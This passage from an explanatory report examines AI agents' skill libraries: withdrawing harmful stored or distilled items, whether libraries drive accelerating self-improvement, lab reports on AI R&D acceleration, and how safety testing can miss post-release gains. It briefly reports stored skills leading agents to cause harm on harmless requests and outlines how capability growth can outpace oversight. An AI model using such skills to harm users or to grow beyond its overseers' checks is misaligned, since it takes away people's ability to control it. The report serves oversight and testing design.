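If `reorder` has already bought a thousand items at the wrong price, deleting the skill won't return the money. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that accounts for such actions. When the system withdraws a belief, it also withdraws the beliefs that depend on it, and quarantines summaries and shared copies until it can rebuild them. It logs reversible actions as needing correction and irreversible ones as damage it can't undo.

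At this stage, the system only logs and doesn't carry out the corrections itself. Prevention is more useful. MemTX blocks an irreversible action, such as a refund, while new information that could affect it is still unchecked. Of the nine methods tested, only MemTX caused no harm with any of the five models, but Li and colleagues designed the tests themselves around the kinds of failure that MemTX is meant to prevent.

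A marketplace can remove a skill from its listing, but not from the libraries of agents that have already installed it. If each copy keeps its content hash, the marketplace can publish the hash and ask users to delete any file that matches. A copy that an agent has edited or merged into another skill will have a different hash, so users would miss it unless the agent had recorded where the text came from.

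### Contents that have become part of the model

A bad item is hardest to remove after it has been distilled into a model's weights. Li describes systems that distil skills this way as working at two speeds. The agent quickly edits written skills after its tasks, while a slower process trains selected behaviour into the model. MetaClaw periodically trains common skills into the model, while K2-Agent also considers how well the skills have worked.

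Choosing skills because they are common is risky, since agents in SkillFlow often used skills that didn't help them. Li also warns that training can preserve mistakes as well as discoveries.

MetaClaw trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original model. Detaching the adapter removes everything it has learned, not just the bad skill. Suppose a system trains a new adapter each month, and in June somebody discovers that a skill from March was harmful. The operators could restore February's adapter and repeat the later training without that skill, but only if they had saved that adapter and recorded what went into each round.

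Even that may not be enough. From March on, a model that had absorbed the harmful skill was writing the library's new skills. In principle, all of these new skills depend on the harmful one, so a dependency graph would no longer help separate good items from bad. The model might also rewrite the deleted skill in different words. Li raises a related worry, that repeated training could make a model propose skills increasingly like those it has already absorbed, but no system in the survey ran long enough to test this.

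Unlearning takes less computation than retraining. It adjusts a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain data, while changing its other behaviour as little as possible. Zhao and colleagues tested this on an adapter for a model with 7 billion weights that had learned to use software tools. They compared repairing the stored items, the weights, both or neither.

| What they repaired | Actions that still used withdrawn information | Withdrawn behaviour suppressed in the model |
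|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 8.7% |
| Weights only | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| Stored items only | 0% | 12.5% |
| Both | 0% | 86.4% |

Cleaning the library left the model almost unchanged, and unlearning left the bad items in the library. Retraining the adapter without the withdrawn data suppressed 91.8% of the behaviour but took 8.4 times as much computing as the unlearning method in the table. For this one small model, unlearning was nearly as effective as retraining.

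A behaviour suppressed in tests may still be in the weights, and Zhao and colleagues say their method shouldn't be taken as exact erasure. The method also requires knowing which training examples came from the withdrawn item, so a system that kept no such records couldn't use it.

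## How much self-improvement could this produce, and would safety testing notice?

Libraries of skills and lemmas have made some AI systems better at some tasks, but nobody has shown that they can produce fast self-improvement. Even slow gains are a problem for safety testing, because companies do much of their testing before they release a model, and the library grows after release.

### Three different claims

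When people say that an AI system improves itself through its library, they may mean any of three things:

- **One-time gain.** The system does better with the library than without it.
- **Continuing gain.** The system keeps getting better as the library grows.
- **Accelerating gain.** The items already stored make new ones quicker to produce.

The table shows how three made-up systems might differ. Each cell gives the number of tasks completed out of 100, followed by the number of days the system needs to add its next 100 useful items.

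| Useful items stored | One-time gain | Continuing gain | Accelerating gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 tasks, 10 days | 40 tasks, 10 days | 40 tasks, 10 days |
| 100 | 55 tasks, 10 days | 55 tasks, 10 days | 55 tasks, 8 days |
| 200 | 55 tasks, 10 days | 62 tasks, 10 days | 62 tasks, 6 days |
| 400 | 55 tasks, 10 days | 70 tasks, 10 days | 70 tasks, 4 days |

To show a one-time gain, researchers need to compare the same model with and without its library at equal cost. To show a continuing gain, they need to compare the model's scores when it uses smaller and larger versions of the library. Both experiments measure only task scores, so neither can show an accelerating gain. For that, researchers need to measure k with the frozen-model experiment from the section on compounding.

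Gains can continue for a long time without accelerating. An office agent might learn to file expenses one week and book travel the next, completing more kinds of tasks every week. But knowing how to file expenses doesn't help it learn to book travel.

Only accelerating gains could lead to a runaway process. Continuing gains are enough to make a safety test out of date.

### Why gains might come fast

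Ye and colleagues, who developed ProofEvolve, call automated theorem proving "a natural foundation for recursive self-improvement in scientific discovery". Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps build better AI, which can then help even more. They point out that a system that keeps its experience in its weights must be trained again before a new result can help with later problems. A system with a library can use the result on the next problem. Since Lean's kernel checks every addition, errors in proofs don't accumulate as the library grows.

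Libraries are also easy to copy. Li describes a shared library as a link between individual and collective learning, citing SkillClaw, which uses evidence from many users to improve a common set of skills. If 1,000 agents each added a different skill in a day, every agent could start the next day with 1,000 new skills.

A library can also outlast the model that wrote it. Written skills can usually move to a new base model, and so can code if the new model can run it, but an adapter works only with the model it was trained for. A company could replace its model every few months and keep the written skills and usable code its agents had stored.

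*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper whose authors include Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, makes a broader argument about what many AI copies could do by sharing what they know. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, the paper describes a scenario in which 1,000 copies of a human-level AI grow tenfold every year, reaching 100 million after five years. If they shared their knowledge and thought a hundred times faster than people, they could together amount to a superintelligence even if no single copy became smarter than a person. The paper also discusses six obstacles. A library is one way for the copies to share knowledge, and it suits this scenario well because it requires no change to the model.

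### What would hold the gains back

Agents that work separately often discover the same things. Suppose a job involves 1,000 useful procedures and each agent finds one at random. A hundred agents would find about 95 different procedures, a thousand would find about 632, and ten thousand would find nearly all of them. Going from a thousand agents to ten thousand adds only 58% more procedures. Dividing up the work reduces the overlap, but the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem divided up their work and still repeated about 200,000 statements.

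Checking can also be slow. Lean can check a typical lemma in seconds, but testing a new training method may require training a model with it. If a laboratory can run ten such experiments at a time and each takes a week, it can check about 520 ideas a year, however quickly its agents produce them. Other parts of research, such as deciding which problem matters most, have no reliable verifier.

The work that a library doesn't speed up also limits how much it can help. Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, wrote a post about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. Commenters on the post considered a strict case in which coding takes half of researchers' time and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding took no time, the researchers could at most double their output. Similarly, a library that made half the work ten times faster and left the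 rest unchanged would make the whole about 1.8 times faster.

The frozen model may also limit improvement if, as Ratchet's developers expect, a library only makes the model more reliable at what it can already do. Li's survey finds that weaker models tend to gain more from skills, so some of what a library adds may be knowledge that a stronger model already has. Upkeep can also eventually take all the time available for adding new items, as the Mathlib example showed.

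Whether gains accelerate depends on how much each one gives back. Suppose an improvement of 10% helps a system find another of 5%, which leads to another of 2.5%, and so on. The total approaches 20%. In general, if each gain produces a further gain f times its size, then

total gain = first gain / (1 − f).

With f at 0.9, the first 10% would eventually become 100%. With f at 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and the process would continue until something else stopped it. But f would probably fall over time as a system used up the easiest improvements. So AI could noticeably speed up its own development without a runaway process.

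### Do stored programs speed up AI research?

Such a loop would matter most in AI research, because better tools for building AI could lead to better models, which could then write better tools. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, is a small example. It keeps a database of programs, has language models propose changes to promising ones, and scores the results automatically. One program it found cut the training time of a Gemini model by 1%, so code from the database helped train the same family of models that had written it. But 1% is a small gain, and AlphaEvolve's developers had to choose a problem with an exact measure of success.

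*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own software while its base model stays frozen. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions, any of which can be the starting point for a new one. Its score on a set of real software bugs rose from 20% to 50%. It also did better than a version in which the agent that wrote the changes never improved. That comparison is some of the best evidence for accelerating gains, because it suggests that better agents were better at making further improvements. However, the system used scores from the same benchmark to choose between versions, which may have inflated the result. It also improved the agent's software as a whole rather than a growing library.

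### What the laboratories report about their own progress

The most detailed outside study of a whole laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table shows how much the estimates vary. Most of its figures come from Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a summary of the assessment, and the last comes from Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

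| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| One indicator in the private version of an Anthropic report from August | 1.97 times |

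METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, other changes alone would have raised it to only about 1.2 times the old pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change and found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year.

These figures don't show how much of AI's contribution came from stored code or skills rather than from better models or more agents. They also mostly concern tasks with clear answers, where a library's verifier would work best, so they may overstate the effect on the rest of research. Outsiders can't easily check the conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

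The assessment surprised some forecasters. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz suggests that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. That would require each round of improvement to keep producing as much further improvement as it does now.

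Surveys of researchers are weaker evidence than measurements of progress. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. In one system card, heavy AI users gave a median estimate of 2x for their own speed-up. A commenter in an online discussion started by wunan doubted this figure because an earlier METR study had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

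Google DeepMind's statements about self-improvement seem to conflict. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also finds that some parts of the research are becoming automated while people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google credited Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

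The two statements may be compatible. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) uses the term for AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors. Such help can contribute to progress without speeding up the whole process much. The share of code changes in which AI did roughly three quarters or more of the work rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, but 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Google also released three more Gemini 4 models after the October report, so Kavukcuoglu may have had newer results in mind.

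In the *Financial Times* interview, which appeared in Arabic as Morris (2026), *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, Kavukcuoglu also attributed the progress to investments chosen six or seven months earlier that had gradually produced results. Neither the October report nor the interview isolates the effect of libraries. Google could measure it by giving the same model the agents' stored code and skills from April and from September, and comparing how much research it completed with each.

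Several industry leaders, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, have signed a joint statement warning that AI capabilities could begin to advance too fast for people to understand or control. The statement, which Clark quotes, doesn't single out libraries as the cause.

### Do safety rules cover what a system gains after release?

Existing safety rules take into account that a model's abilities can change after release, mostly because people give it new tools or train it further. Some of their provisions could also cover a constantly changing library, although the rules were not written for one.

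- **The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025).** Companies that sign it must update their safety report on a model if its capabilities change materially, for example through further training, additional tools or more computing per task. For their most capable models, they normally have to send an update at least every six months.
- **OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025).** It covers new models, agent systems that substantially extend what AI can do, and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model.
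- **Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025).** Evaluators should add suitable software around a model, so that the tests also reflect the systems people are likely to build with it.
- **Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.** Its 2024 version called for a new assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. In 2026, Anthropic issued risk reports in February and August.

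Safety testing could still miss improvements from a library. If each of 1,000 edits raises an agent's success rate by 0.02 percentage points, no single edit is a material change, but together they add 20 points. At Li's estimate of 100 to 1,000 edits a day, an agent would also make between 18,000 and 180,000 edits in the six months between reports.

The company that makes the model may not know that the library exists. OpenAI tested the safety of GPT-5.5 Instant without the surrounding safeguards, to see how the model itself behaved, and continued to monitor it after launch. Monitoring can reveal changes in what users ask for or what the model produces, but a customer may keep the agent's library on its own computers. If the model's weights are public, the customer can run the whole system there.

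Some rules set limits on the pace of AI research rather than on what a model can do in a test. Google's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro has separate critical levels for accelerating and automating AI research, partly because progress could become too fast for human oversight. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Such limits would cover a library that sped up the company's own research, because they apply whatever the cause, but not a customer's agent that had become better at breaking into computers.

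Companies may also notice too late that they have crossed such a limit. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2, but the private version said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after that date. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, went further and concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

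### Testing a system with and without its library

A periodic test could measure the model with its library, then repeat the same tasks without the library. The tasks would have to be new, since the library may contain answers to old ones. For example, a company might test an agent in January, before release, and again in July to see how well it finds security flaws.

| Run | Flaws found out of 1,000 |
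|---|---|
| January, no library | 200 |
| July, library removed | 210 |
| July, library removed, but with extra attempts | 260 |
| July, with the library | 420 |

The extra attempts in the third run use as much extra computing as the library does. The first two runs differ by 10 flaws, which chance alone can produce with this many tasks, so there is no sign that the model itself has changed. The extra computing accounts for another 50 flaws, and the library for the remaining 160. A company that repeated only the January test would have missed almost all of the increase.

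When success rates are around 20%, two runs of 100 tasks can easily differ by ten percentage points by chance. With 1,000 tasks, they rarely differ by more than about 3.5 points by chance. A small test therefore can't distinguish the small gains that a library may add every week from chance.

Such a test should cover more than finding security flaws. Testers should also give the agent harmless requests, because Mao and colleagues found that stored skills can lead an agent to cause harm in response to them. They could also measure how long a task the agent can complete, and how quickly it adds useful new items with its current library and with an older copy. If it adds them faster with the current library, that would be an early sign of accelerating gains.

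A fixed schedule would not be enough. A company could also repeat the test after a certain number of edits, or when an agent imports skills from elsewhere or gets permission to use a new tool. A new base model is another good reason to retest, because the company will have tested the new model only without the old library, and the old library only with a weaker model.

Companies can't test every customer's library, but they could try to predict how much one would add to a model's abilities. Before release, testers could let the model spend several weeks building the best library it can in a risky field, such as computer security, and then test the model with and without that library. This would still underestimate the gain if customers' agents had more time or better feedback, so large customers would also need to run the same comparison and report big differences.

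Some existing tests are too easy to show how much a library helps. According to a thread quoted in the discussion started by wunan, an Anthropic system card described all of the company's tests of AI research ability as close to saturation, meaning that the model already scored near the maximum. A library can't raise such a score much. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

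Removing the library also doesn't remove anything the company has distilled into the model's weights. If the agent stored a method for finding flaws and the company later trained the model on it, the agent might do just as well without the library. The testers should therefore keep the January version of the model and run it on the July tasks too.
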